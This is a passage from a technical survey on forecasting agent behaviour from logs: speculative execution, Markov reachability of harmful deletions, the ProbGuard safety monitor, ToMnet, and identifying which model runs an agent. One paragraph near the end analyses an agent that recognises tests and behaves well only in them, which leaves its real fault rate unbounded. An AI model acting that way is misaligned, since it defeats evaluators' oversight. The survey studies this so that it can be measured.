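The comparison between plans and simulation is weakened because it also compares different agents. Chung and colleagues did not simulate MuZero or Thinker. These agents look five steps ahead at every move, so simulating five moves would require a world model that works for ten. They also trained only one agent of each kind for each degraded setting, and all the results come from one game. Within that game, the large benefit from seeing MuZero's plan is well supported, but the claim that plans are more robust than simulations is less certain.

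### Guessing a language model's actions early

Much of the recent work on forecasting the actions of language-model agents aims to save time. An agent may spend seconds composing a command and then wait for the result. In speculative execution, a faster forecaster guesses the command while the agent is still composing it, and the system runs the guess immediately. If the agent issues the same command, the system has already started running it. Otherwise, the system discards the result of the guess. This is also a convenient test of forecasting, because the system soon compares each guess with the agent's real command.

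In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 with low reasoning effort to predict the chess moves of GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. One of its three guesses matched the real move 54.7% of the time, and play took 19.5% less time. In a retail customer-service test, the forecaster had to predict the customer's next message and then the tool calls the agent would make in response. It predicted between 22% and 38% of the calls correctly, depending on the model.

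In their basic method, even a perfect forecaster can cut the running time by at most half. The system makes no new guess while it collects the result of a correct one, so at most every second call gets a head start. Guessing more steps ahead raises the theoretical limit to nearly all of the running time, but errors multiply with each step. For agents that produce a token per millisecond, Chen and colleagues calculate that guessing five steps ahead instead of one raises the possible saving from 25.7% to 65.2%. But all five guesses are right only 1.2% of the time.

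Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by forecasting only that the agent will run a particular slow command at some later point. In their data, 17% of commands account for 97% of the time spent running tools. Their system starts the predicted command early in an isolated copy of the environment. It uses the result if the agent later issues exactly that command and the real environment is still in the state from which the copy was made. The system does not need to predict which files, or how many, the agent will read in between. In replays of recorded runs, this method saved between 11.8% and 32.5% of the total time, depending on how fast the agent produced text, compared with between 4.3% and 12.2% for the best competing method.

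Running the command also provides information that no forecaster could infer from the trace. Chen and colleagues contrast a comparison of two files, whose result a model can often predict, with the metrics from a training run, which depend on a computation that hasn't happened yet. The simulation approach that worked well in Sokoban would work poorly for predicting such metrics.

A log of earlier runs can improve these forecasts. In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini to predict an agent's action, the environment's response, or the response followed by the agent's next action. They counted an action as correct only if all its arguments matched. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts with no memory of earlier tasks and with the best of several kinds of memory.

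| Benchmark | What the model forecasts | No memory | Best memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | action | 19.8 | 23.7 |
| VisualWebArena (web browsing with images) | action | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | response | 16.3 | 40.0 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | response | 17.6 | 33.8 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | response, then action | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions answered by searching) | response, then action | 20.5 | 27.5 |

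The benchmarks differ too much to show which kind of forecast is hardest, but they do show which records help. One form of memory was a table of how often each type of action follows another, much like the small machines in the previous section. Combined with a short list of common confusions, it improved accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Retrieving similar situations from past runs usually helped more. On ALFWorld and PDDL, the largest gain came from also showing the forecaster its own past mistakes, which added 14.8 and 14.0 points.

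Even the best results are low compared with those for activity symbols. On Tau2-Bench, Cho and colleagues' LSTM correctly predicted the type of the next step about 80% of the time. Li and colleagues' forecaster had to predict the exact call without seeing the preceding response, and was correct 19.9% of the time.

An agent can also forecast its own actions. *SPORK* (2026) interrupts Qwen3-32B near the start of its output and forces it to name a tool. On five benchmarks, the forced answer predicted the tool that the model eventually called. The method needs no second model or past traces, but it predicts only as far as the end of the current step.

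Speculative execution has to keep wrong guesses from doing damage. Li and colleagues allow only actions that read data, and *TomasuLLM* (2026) hides the effects of a guessed action until the agent issues the matching one. With these precautions, the forecast changes how quickly the agent gets a result but not the result itself. The extra requests may still slow down a busy server, as *Reducing Latency of LLM Search Agent via Speculation-based Algorithm-System Co-Design* (2025) warns.

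### The chance of ever reaching a bad state

Often it matters only whether an event will happen, not which steps lead to it. For example, an operator may want to know how likely a coding agent is to delete something important at any point. If the agent's behaviour depends only on its current state, one can model it as a Markov chain and compute this likelihood from the probabilities of single steps. The probability of ever reaching a given state is called its reachability probability.

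Suppose that a log gives these transition probabilities, and that a run ends with either a harmful deletion or a normal finish:

| From | To read | To edit | To harmful deletion | To finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | – | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| edit | 0.50 | – | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The immediate risk from "read" is 10%. Let r be the probability that an agent now in "read" will ever make a harmful deletion, and e the same probability from "edit". Then

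r = 0.10 + 0.70 e

e = 0.05 + 0.50 r.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives r = 0.135 + 0.35 r, so r is about 21% and e about 15%. The eventual risk from "read" is twice the immediate risk because the agent may cycle between reading and editing several times. Applied one step at a time, the same equations give a risk of 13.5% within two steps, 17% within three and 19.5% within five.

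Now suppose the agent's behaviour also depends on something the states don't record. It never makes a harmful deletion on its first read, but it does so on 28.6% of later reads, perhaps because it has seen its edit fail. On first and later reads alike, it moves on to an edit 70% of the time and otherwise finishes. Across all reads, a large log would show the same rates as before (70% edits, 10% harmful deletions and 20% finishes), so a forecaster that counts transitions would build the same chain. When the agent returns to "read" after an edit, the chain still gives an eventual risk of 21%, but the true risk is 49%.

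The chain's 21% is still correct at the start of the run because a chain built from plain counts always reproduces the share of runs that ended in deletion, provided every logged run starts in the same state and continues to its end. This holds whatever the hidden dependence. But an operator could get that number by counting the runs. Operators build a chain to estimate how the risk changes during a run, and a hidden dependence can make those estimates wrong.

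One solution is to split "read" into "first read" and "later read", though this leaves fewer observations of each. Some splitting seems worthwhile in real logs. Cho and colleagues estimate that, on SWE-agent, knowing the last activity leaves 1.06 bits of uncertainty about the next one, and knowing the last two leaves 0.80 bits. *TRACER* (2026), a method for finding the right tool in a large collection, uses all the calls the agent has already made in the current turn. Earlier calls can help distinguish between next steps that look equally plausible from the last call alone.

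### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), also known as Pro2Guard, uses reachability to warn of unsafe behaviour before it happens. Experts first choose a few conditions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of true and false conditions is a state. ProbGuard estimates transition probabilities from traces, then computes the probability that a run in each state will stay safe. It intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold.

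This design lets experts put relevant history into the state. One traffic rule in the tests requires a car to stop within ten seconds of a yellow light at a stop line. ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, so a car with nine seconds left is no longer in the same state as a car with one second left.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on seven driving scenarios in the simulator of Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation. They report warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold ProbGuard also raised false alarms on every safe run. At a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, with a median of 6.22 seconds and less than a second in three of the seven scenarios.

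Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built each chain from only 30 traces. By their analysis, a driving chain needs between 185 and 1,016 traces to estimate the risk to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. This is partly because the car's state hardly ever changes from one tenth of a second to the next. The eventual risk depends on the relative frequency of a few rare transitions, and 30 traces may contain very few of them. More traces would not fix a poor choice of states, and the researchers list the assumption that the current state is enough to predict the next one as a primary threat to their results.

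They also tested ProbGuard on a language-model agent, GPT-4o-mini, doing simulated household tasks. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. The table shows the results when ProbGuard stopped any run whose estimated probability of staying safe fell below the threshold.

| Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
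| 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The strictest monitor prevented about 94% of the unsafe runs, but also about 82% of the successful ones. If the monitor's only effect was to stop runs, the results at the four thresholds together imply an AUROC of roughly 0.63, which is slightly better than guessing. The results were better when ProbGuard added a warning to the agent's prompt instead of stopping the run. With warnings at the 0.9 threshold, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of tasks. The risk estimates came from the same method, so the improvement is due to the agent correcting itself after a warning.

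Cho and colleagues got a similarly modest score when they reimplemented ProbGuard for five of their own datasets. Its AUROC for predicting failure averaged 0.641, compared with 0.817 for a classifier using the features they record for each state of their machine. They favoured ProbGuard by reporting the best of 20 configurations on each dataset. But they had no expert-written conditions for these datasets, so they used the last activity as the state, which removed the method's main strength.

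Cho and colleagues attribute the gap partly to ProbGuard having too few visits to each state. This explanation is unconvincing, because their own machine also has one state per activity. Their classifier also used other information, such as message lengths and error rates, which probably accounts for much of the difference. In addition, ProbGuard needs a designated bad state, and they used the activities most typical of failed runs. A coding agent that submits a wrong fix may never enter such a state.

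## Recognising an unfamiliar agent from a few past runs

A small state machine for SWE-agent takes about 700 runs to learn by Cho and colleagues' formula, and a ProbGuard chain for a self-driving car can take a thousand. Often only a few runs exist, for example when a company has just replaced its coding agent, or when a buyer's agent is bargaining with a seller's agent it has never met. A forecaster that has learned from many other agents can still do well, because a few runs may show which of those agents the new one resembles.

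Such a forecast has two ingredients. The prior is what the forecaster expects of any new agent, given the population it has learned from. The agent's own runs then shift the weight between the kinds of agent in that population. If k stands for a kind of agent,

P( k | runs ) ∝ P( k ) × P( runs | k ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The forecast for the next action is an average of what each kind would do, weighted by these probabilities.

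### ToMnet

Older methods of modelling opponents usually start from a list of agent types that a researcher has written down, or assume that agents plan more or less rationally. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network to learn for itself how agents vary. They called it ToMnet, after "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. It has three parts:

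- The character net reads the agent's past episodes one at a time, turns each into a short list of numbers, and adds the lists together. The sum is the agent's character embedding.
- The mental-state net reads the current episode so far, together with the character embedding.
- The prediction net combines both outputs with the current state of the world. It forecasts the next action, the objects the agent will take, and the places it will visit.

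Each training example pairs a few past episodes of one unlabelled agent with a question about another episode of the same agent. Training on many agents encodes a prior over agents' behaviour in the network's weights. The weights then stay fixed, and an embedding of a new agent's past episodes represents what is particular to that agent.

In the first experiment, agents moved around an 11-by-11 grid with five possible actions (up, down, left, right and stay). Each agent chose its actions at random with its own fixed probabilities, wherever it was. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of probabilities, with a single parameter α. When α is 0.01, nearly every agent has one action that it almost always takes. When α is 3, most agents are erratic. For an agent that has taken action a on c of n observed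 occasions, the best forecast is

P( next is a ) = ( c + α ) / ( n + 5α ).

With α = 1, this is the add-one smoothing that Cho and colleagues applied to their transition counts, so they also used a prior. After a single observed action, the chance that the agent repeats it is 96% (1.01/1.05) in the nearly deterministic population and 25% (4/16) in the erratic one.

The formula also gives how much a wrong prior worsens the forecast. The table shows the expected cross-entropy, in bits, of forecasting an agent's second action after seeing its first.

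| Forecaster's prior | Agent is nearly deterministic | Agent is erratic |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly deterministic (α = 0.01) | 0.31 | 5.05 |
| Erratic (α = 3) | 2.02 | 2.31 |
| Half of each | 0.82 | 2.69 |
| None, all actions equally likely | 2.32 | 2.32 |

A forecaster that wrongly expects deterministic agents does more than twice as badly as one that ignores the observation. A forecaster that makes the opposite mistake loses 1.71 bits more than one with the right prior, but still does better than one that ignores the observation. A mixed forecaster, which allows for both kinds of agent, loses at most about half a bit. It also distinguishes the two kinds quickly. If the second action repeats the first, the probability that the agent is nearly deterministic rises from 50% to 79%, and if not, it falls to 5%.

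Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each population, and each network's forecasts closely matched those of the exact formula. A network trained on one population did worse on agents from another, and a network trained on both made forecasts that allowed for both kinds of agent. They note that these results are unsurprising, since earlier work had shown that neural networks can learn this sort of inference.

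### Agents with goals

The next agents planned optimal routes to one of four objects, and each strongly preferred one of them. ToMnet's forecasts improved as it was given more of an agent's past moves. They beat chance even when it was given none, because all these agents behave alike in some places. For instance, any of them will take the only object within reach.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave 20% of the agents such a large penalty for moving that they generally took the nearest object. From an episode in which an agent made a long detour to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the orange object again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had instead taken the shortest path to a nearby green object, ToMnet generally predicted that the agent would take whatever object was close. The second episode is less informative because the agent may have been avoiding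 the movement penalty or may prefer the green object.

The hardest agents to forecast were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind and received only their own last action and reward. Others saw a 5-by-5 window around themselves, and some of these also had a memory. ToMnet learned from 120 agents and was tested on 120 new ones, but each set came from only 30 trained networks, each used four times with the objects relabelled. The table gives ToMnet's loss in predicting the new agents' next actions, converted to bits on the assumption that the published figures use natural logarithms.

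| What the forecaster uses besides the current state | Bits per step |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.62 |
| The current episode | 1.41 |
| Past episodes | 1.24 |
| Both | 1.05 |
| Both, but with another agent's character embedding | 2.44 |

Past episodes improved ToMnet's predictions more than the current episode did, and using both improved them most. Giving ToMnet another agent's embedding made its predictions worse than treating all five actions as equally likely, which would score 2.32. It had learned to rely heavily on the agent's identity. The embeddings also showed that the sighted agents without memory fell into two groups, one following walls on the left and the other on the right, which the researchers had not known.

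A prior of this kind depends on the order of the training data. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) trained ToMnet to tell whether an agent was trying to find, reach or pick up an object. When the training data mixed all 32 types of agent, ToMnet was right 88.1% of the time on agents that searched at random. When it trained on one type after another without returning to earlier ones, accuracy fell to 53.2% with one ordering and 36.6% with the reverse. The paper's own network, designed to handle different characters better, fell from 91.0% to 55.6% and 47.3% with the same two orderings. A company that updates its forecaster only on the newest agent could lose the prior in the same way.

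### False beliefs

A forecaster often knows things that the agent doesn't. Psychologists use the Sally–Anne test to see whether children allow for this. Sally puts a marble away and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested whether ToMnet could predict the behaviour of an agent with a false belief. The agent had to visit a subgoal before returning to its preferred object, and the objects had a 10% chance of swapping places when it reached the subgoal. An agent with a 5-by-5 window could see only two squares in each direction, so if the swap happened further away, it headed back to the object's old location. ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including the swap, and still predicted this. However, it also incorrectly predicted that agents would react slightly to changes they couldn't see.

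ToMnet showed the same pattern when its training data contained no swaps. Presumably it had already learned from ordinary episodes how little agents respond to things outside their view. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that this ability can arise simply from observing competent agents with limited sight, and they do not attribute it to a special feature of the network. They also trained ToMnet to predict where an agent believed each object was, but this required the agents' own reports as training labels. They doubt that this approach will scale, since such reports are scarcer in the real world and nobody can collect them about everything.

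### Bargaining with a stranger

*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. In its bargaining game, two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which usually loses value the longer they take to agree. In its negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. Both games include free-text messages. The forecaster predicts whether an agent will accept the current offer and, if the agent makes the next offer, how much it will propose.

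The prior came from 13 agents with identical prompts, each running on a different language model, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test agents came from 34 teams in a student competition. Shapira and colleagues counted each revised version as a new agent, which brought the total to 91. The test agents all used Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but differed in their prompts, control logic and hand-written rules.

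They turned every decision into a row of a table, with columns for the state of the game, the dialogue and the identity of the agent. They gave TabPFN, a pretrained network that predicts missing entries in tables, up to 3,000 decisions by the 13 known agents and all the decisions from up to 16 of the new agent's past games. In the full version, a small language model also reads the current game as if it were about to make the decision itself. The forecaster discards this model's answer and uses its hidden activations as extra columns. Because the activations come from the small model, the method needs no access to the agent's internals, unlike the Sokoban experiments by Chung and colleagues, which used the target's own hidden layers.

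With 16 past games, the AUROC for predicting acceptance was as follows.

| Forecaster | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the past games in its prompt | 0.770 | 0.785 |
| Table with game and text columns | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Table with hidden activations added | 0.831 | 0.852 |

The last row uses the best of three small models for each game, which slightly inflates its scores. With Gemma-2-2B in both games, the negotiation score is 0.826. However, Shapira and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each agent, so a forecaster could not score higher just by knowing that some agents accept more readily than others. This avoids the main problem with pooled scores for coding agents.

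Knowing the particular agent improved predictions much more in bargaining than in negotiation. With 16 past games instead of none, the best AUROC rose from about 0.67 to 0.83 in bargaining and from about 0.81 to 0.85 in negotiation. Deleting the column that marks which rows belong to the new agent lowered performance by 5.2 points in bargaining and 0.9 in negotiation. An unfamiliar agent's reply to a price offer in negotiation apparently depends mostly on the price and the rules, so the prior already predicts it well.

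The pattern was similar for predicting the size of the next offer. On a $10,000 split, using the hidden activations reduced the typical error from $552 to $473, but it did not clearly improve forecasts in negotiation. For the median agent, prompting Gemini directly gave worse forecasts of bargaining offers than always predicting the agent's average offer.

The comparison with direct prompting is not entirely fair, because Gemini did not receive the 3,000 decisions by other agents and had to answer without reasoning first. In a pilot with five agents per game, letting it reason raised its AUROC from 0.733 to 0.806 in bargaining with 16 past games, but lowered it from 0.720 to 0.642 in negotiation. The full table method scored 0.881 and 0.750 on the same cases. With eight past games in bargaining, Gemini with reasoning scored about the same as the table method (0.860 against 0.857). Ten agents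 are too few for a firm conclusion, and newer models might do better. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because each version of an agent played only a few configurations of the game, so most of the games to be forecast probably had the same set-up as games already in the log.

### One number behind many answers

A log often shows how an agent handled one question about a case, when the forecaster needs to predict how it will handle another question about it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could connect an agent's answers to such questions. They asked nine language models 16 questions about each of 500 patients, such as how likely the patient was to have kidney disease and whether to screen for it. They did the same for 500 positions in Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and for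 500 social-science experiments with unknown results.

Their model assumes that all 16 answers depend on one hidden value z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j,

log-odds( yes ) = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds( z ), with βⱼ > 0.

Given z, the answers must be independent of each other, so z plays the same role as an agent's sufficient state. If a model puts the probability of kidney disease at 15%, one would expect it to screen the patient when the threshold it is given for screening is 10%, but not when the threshold is 20%.

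Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from three answers about probability and used it to predict 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the more capable models, the concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values, was between 0.8 and 0.95. The forecasts explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the most capable models, forecasts remained accurate in a subject area, or with a way of posing the decision, that had not been used to fit the equations. Allowing two hidden values or a more flexible curve brought no improvement. For the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive performance that all the other answers together provided. (That question is about the patient. "Forecasting a language model from its written reasoning, and asking it to forecast itself" covers questions about the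 model's own behaviour.)

These results are impressive, but the task made prediction easier. Only one of the 13 decisions left the model to choose its own threshold. Four stated the threshold outright, and the other eight implied one through the payoffs of a bet or the relative severity of errors. A capable model that follows instructions will therefore be predictable once we know the probability it assigns. Weaker models did not apply the stated thresholds consistently, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Forecasting such a model requires knowing how it responds to each kind of question as well as the probability it assigns. It would also be useful to know how well z works when estimated from a different model's answers to the same case. If it worked equally well, z would carry more information about the patient than about the model.

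Smolin and Wilder also asked whether a belief belongs to a model or to one conversation with it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in answers about the same case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. Answers also generally predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning. An old run can therefore predict the current one poorly even when the weights and the case are the same.

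### Which model is behind the agent?

A forecaster that recognises the language model inside an unfamiliar agent can use everything it has recorded about that model. Agentic systems often hide which model they use, and some providers may misstate it. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified the model by giving agents awkward strings to copy into a tool call, such as an identifier containing an invisible character. Language models split text into tokens differently, and some splits make a malformed call more likely. When a call is malformed, the tool returns an error and the agent tries to repair the call.

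Zhao and colleagues used a Markov chain to model the sequence of repairs made by each of six candidate models. They instructed the five open-weight models to claim to be the sixth, GPT-4o. A classifier based on writing style identified 29.6% of the agents correctly. The Markov chains identified 65.2% from one string, 92.8% from ten and 96.0% from 50.

The candidates included two sizes of Llama 3 and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, and the models in each pair shared a tokeniser. With only the first outcome, accuracy within each pair was 50%, the same as guessing. Including the repairs raised it to 93% for Llama and 97% for Qwen. The smaller Llama model tended to cut the string short and fail again, while the larger one more often escaped the problematic character. Counting the repairs without their order gave an overall accuracy of 77.0%, so the order carries much of the information.

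An agent's ordinary work can also reveal which model it runs on. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports nearly 90% accuracy in recognising coding agents from their traces alone, where guessing would give 11%. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) uses the order and timing of a browser agent's actions, and defines its task as identifying a model driven through a given harness. The method in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) needs six test runs of a coding agent and fits its reference data separately for each harness. These methods therefore recognise a combination of model and harness. Zhao and colleagues can also only choose among models they have already profiled.

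Cho and colleagues' failure predictors became less accurate when moved from one model to another, so knowing which model an agent runs on is useful for forecasting. But it is not enough, because knowing the specific agent still improved forecasts a lot in the bargaining study, where the student agents all ran on two closely related models.

### When past runs are not enough

Suppose two coding agents behave identically in every situation in the log. One deletes old backups when the disk is full and the other doesn't, but the disk was never full in any of those runs. The log is equally probable under both agents, so by the formula for P( k | runs ), the odds between them stay at their prior value, no matter how many more runs with plenty of disk space we add.

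ToMnet had the same problem on a small scale. A blind agent can't act on its preference for an object, so ToMnet could not infer the preference and relied on its prior. Past behaviour also gave it little evidence to distinguish agents with a 7-by-7 window from those with a 9-by-9 one. The two Llama models looked the same until a tool call failed. Zhao and colleagues could tell them apart by causing failures on purpose, but to expose the backup problem, someone has to think of filling the disk. Otherwise only the prior can help, as it did when ToMnet predicted reactions to swaps it had never seen, and the log can't be used to check whether the prior is right.

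Another problem arises if the prompt or weights change midway through the log, because ToMnet adds up its summaries of past episodes and so ignores their order. If a random agent from the nearly deterministic population moves left in ten episodes and up in the eleventh, the Dirichlet formula still gives left a probability of 91%. But if the forecaster allows a 5% chance, before each episode, that a new agent from the same population has taken over, the upward move makes it about 90% likely that this has just happened, because the old agent would almost never have moved up. In the erratic population, one unusual move would be weak evidence of a change.

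Shapira and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each revision as a new agent. Operators can do the same if their traces record the prompt and the model version. When an outside provider replaces the model without notice, a forecaster has to detect the change from behaviour, and can use the identification methods to do so.

An agent that recognises when it is being tested is even harder to forecast. Suppose 1,000 test runs contain no serious fault. If the agent behaves the same way in real use, one can be 95% confident that its fault rate is below about 0.3%. If it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only about 100 runs are informative, and the limit rises to about 3%. If it recognises every test, the runs set no limit. The test log looks the same in all three cases. ("Forecasting how often a new model will misbehave" covers how often models recognise tests.)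 Logs of earlier agents, in both tests and real use, could show how much behaviour usually changes between the two. That would give the forecaster a better prior, but the new agent's test runs could not confirm that this prior applies to it.

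## How sequence models use what happened later

A log of finished runs shows what came after each step as well as what came before it. Suppose an agent in a maze turns left or right with equal probability. Left leads to exit A with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.2. Otherwise the agent comes out at exit B. If we learn that it came out at A, then

P( left | A ) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82.

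If it came out at B, the probability that it turned left is 0.11. On average, knowing the exit lowers the cross-entropy of predicting the turn from 1 bit to 0.60 bits.

The exit is future context, the part of a trace that comes after the step being inferred. If the log recorded the exit but not the turn, 82% is the right estimate of the probability that the agent went left. It also answers the hypothetical question of how often the agent turns left in runs that end at A. But for an agent still at the fork, the right forecast is 50%, because nobody knows the exit yet. If a test gives the forecaster the exit by mistake, the forecaster will score 0.60 bits, when the best possible score without the exit is 1 bit. Machine-learning researchers call this mistake leakage.

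Guessing the exit first would not improve the forecast. Exit A is 55% likely, so weighting the forecast for each exit by that exit's probability gives 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.11 = 0.50, which is the original forecast. A real forecast can use only what is known when someone makes it, and predicting the exit adds no new facts.

Inferring missing actions is useful in its own right because many records lack them. A video of a game, for instance, shows the screen but not which buttons the player pressed. An inverse-dynamics model infers an action from the situations before and after it. In the method of *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018), an agent first tries out actions and learns to infer which action led from one state to the next. It then labels demonstrations that contain only states, and learns to imitate them. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised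 Imitation Learning* (2026) argues that such models need few labelled examples because the relation they learn is simpler and less random than the demonstrator's policy, though how much so depends on the environment. For example, two frames of a video may show that a player moved left without showing why. The approach can't recover actions that don't change the recorded states. Two snapshots of a code repository show what an agent edited in between, but not which files it read.

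### Causal and bidirectional attention

Most of the models in this section are transformers. A transformer represents each item in a trace, such as a state, action or reward, as a list of numbers. It repeatedly updates each list by mixing in information from other items, in proportions called attention weights. With causal attention, which GPT language models use, an item can draw only on itself and earlier items. One pass over a trace therefore gives a prediction for every step, each based only on what precedes it.

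Bidirectional attention lets each item in a sequence draw on later items as well as earlier ones. The network would have nothing to learn if its input already contained the answers, so researchers hide, or "mask", some items and train it to fill them in. A language model trained this way might have to complete "the agent opened the ___ and ran the tests", using words on both sides of the gap. A masked trajectory model does the same with the states and actions of a trace. To get a real forecast from it, researchers hide everything after the present step.

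### One network, several roles

Carroll, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Flexible Inference in Sequential Decision Problems via Bidirectional Transformers*, showed that many standard prediction tasks differ only in which items are visible. Their framework, FlexiBiT, trains one network on randomly chosen masks, then uses a particular mask to select each task. The table lists some of the main roles, using the names that became standard in later papers.

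| Role | Visible items | What the network predicts | Usable in a live forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-action predictor | States and actions so far | The next action | Yes |
| Forward-dynamics model | Current state and action | The next state | Yes, for a stated action |
| Inverse-dynamics model | Current and next state | The action between them | No, the next state is unknown |
| Return-conditioned predictor | The past, plus the total reward still to come | The next action | Only as a hypothetical |
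| Path filler | Some earlier and some later states | The states between them | No, the later states are unknown |

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a 4-by-4 maze, where an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent usually moved in the right direction but sometimes made mistakes. A ten-step run has about two million possible masks, so the network rarely trained on the exact mask used in a test.

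In one test, the network received the agent's position at steps 0, 3 and 6. For step 4, it gave equal probability to two squares. For step 5, it placed the agent on the only square from which the agent could reach the door at step 6. That inference relied on the position at step 6, which a live forecaster at step 3 would not have had.

Wu, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Trajectory Models for Prediction, Representation, and Control*, extended the idea to simulated walking robots and a simulated hand. They changed the training masks so that at least one hidden item in every example had no visible item after it. They reasoned that a network controlling an agent can use only the past, so its training should include predicting from the past alone. Networks trained with these masks often chose better actions than networks trained with purely random masks.

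Their networks are limited as forecasters because they output a single best guess for each item rather than a probability. Training penalises the squared error, so if an agent steers hard left half the time and hard right half the time, the best guess is straight ahead, which the agent never does. *M3PC* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained a similar network to output a probability distribution over actions instead, but it also required these distributions to stay above a minimum level of randomness, to help the agent explore. A forecaster with that requirement would be underconfident about a system that behaves more predictably than the minimum allows.

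Filling in several hidden steps at once can also produce sequences of actions that the agent never takes. If an agent turns left twice or right twice, with equal probability, a forecaster that draws the two turns independently will produce a left followed by a right in a quarter of its simulated runs. When Carroll and colleagues simulated runs, they avoided this problem by predicting one action at a time and adding it to the input before predicting the next.

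### How later steps leak into a test

In a bidirectional network, one visible item after the forecast point can be enough to reveal the answer. Causal attention prevents this, but an early item in the sequence may itself contain information from later. For example, many of these models place a return-to-go beside each state. This is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the run, so nobody can calculate it until the run is over. A label such as "successful run", or a summary that someone wrote after reading the whole trace, also contains later information. The format can reveal it too. If a program pads all traces to the same length with blanks, the number of blanks shows how long each run will last, and run length often predicts failure.

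Carroll and colleagues hid the return in half of their training examples, so the network also learned to predict without it. To check a trained forecaster, one can replace everything after the forecast point with steps from a different run, recalculate all the inputs, and repeat the forecast. If the forecast changes, the forecaster was using information from after that point.

### Comparisons with specialised networks

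Carroll and colleagues found that a general network, able to handle every task, did better than many networks specialised for one task, even without extra training. Extra training on a single task improved it further. Their maze was tiny, so this result alone is weak evidence about larger problems.

Wu and colleagues report that their general network did about as well as specialised networks, or better, in most cases. Their results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, are less consistent. The table shows prediction losses, where lower is better. The expert records come from a skilled agent, and the mixed records from one that was still learning.

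| Task | Specialised simple network | Specialised masked network | General masked network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the action, expert records | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.050 |
| Infer the action, mixed records | 0.240 | 0.219 | 0.534 |
| Predict the next state, expert records | 0.072 | 0.517 | 0.088 |
| Predict the next state, mixed records | 2.179 | 3.310 | 0.493 |

The general network was much worse at inferring actions, but on the mixed records it was far better at predicting states. Wu and colleagues suspect that the specialised masks need more careful tuning to avoid overfitting or underfitting. If so, part of the general network's advantage may be due to insufficient tuning of those masks.

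They judged the two action-choosing roles by the resulting agent's performance, on a scale where an expert scores 100. On the mixed records, the general network scored 29 as a plain next-action predictor and 93 when it received a high return as an input, with the same weights and log in both cases. A forecaster that kept the high return as an input would therefore predict the actions of a much more capable agent than the typical one in the log.

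Wen and colleagues combined several masks to choose actions. Their network first generates sequences of actions using the return-conditioned mask. It then uses the forward-dynamics mask to predict the states each sequence would lead to, and a third mask to predict the rewards. The agent favours the sequences with the best predicted results. On six sets of robot records, this raised the total score from 372.8 to 395.9 without any change to the weights. Replacing the network's own estimates of long-term reward with those of a separately trained model raised the score to 429.8.

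Wen and colleagues also trained one network to propose actions and another to predict states. Planning with this pair was not clearly better than using the action network alone, but planning did help the general network. This supports the idea that learning behaviour and dynamics together is useful. All the training inputs were numerical descriptions of the robot and its surroundings, and the method can't yet handle images. None of these experiments used the text traces of language-model agents.

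A method that chooses better actions does not necessarily make better forecasts. If the target system does not plan, a forecaster that selects the best of several predicted sequences will overestimate how well the system will perform.

### Predicting a future state first

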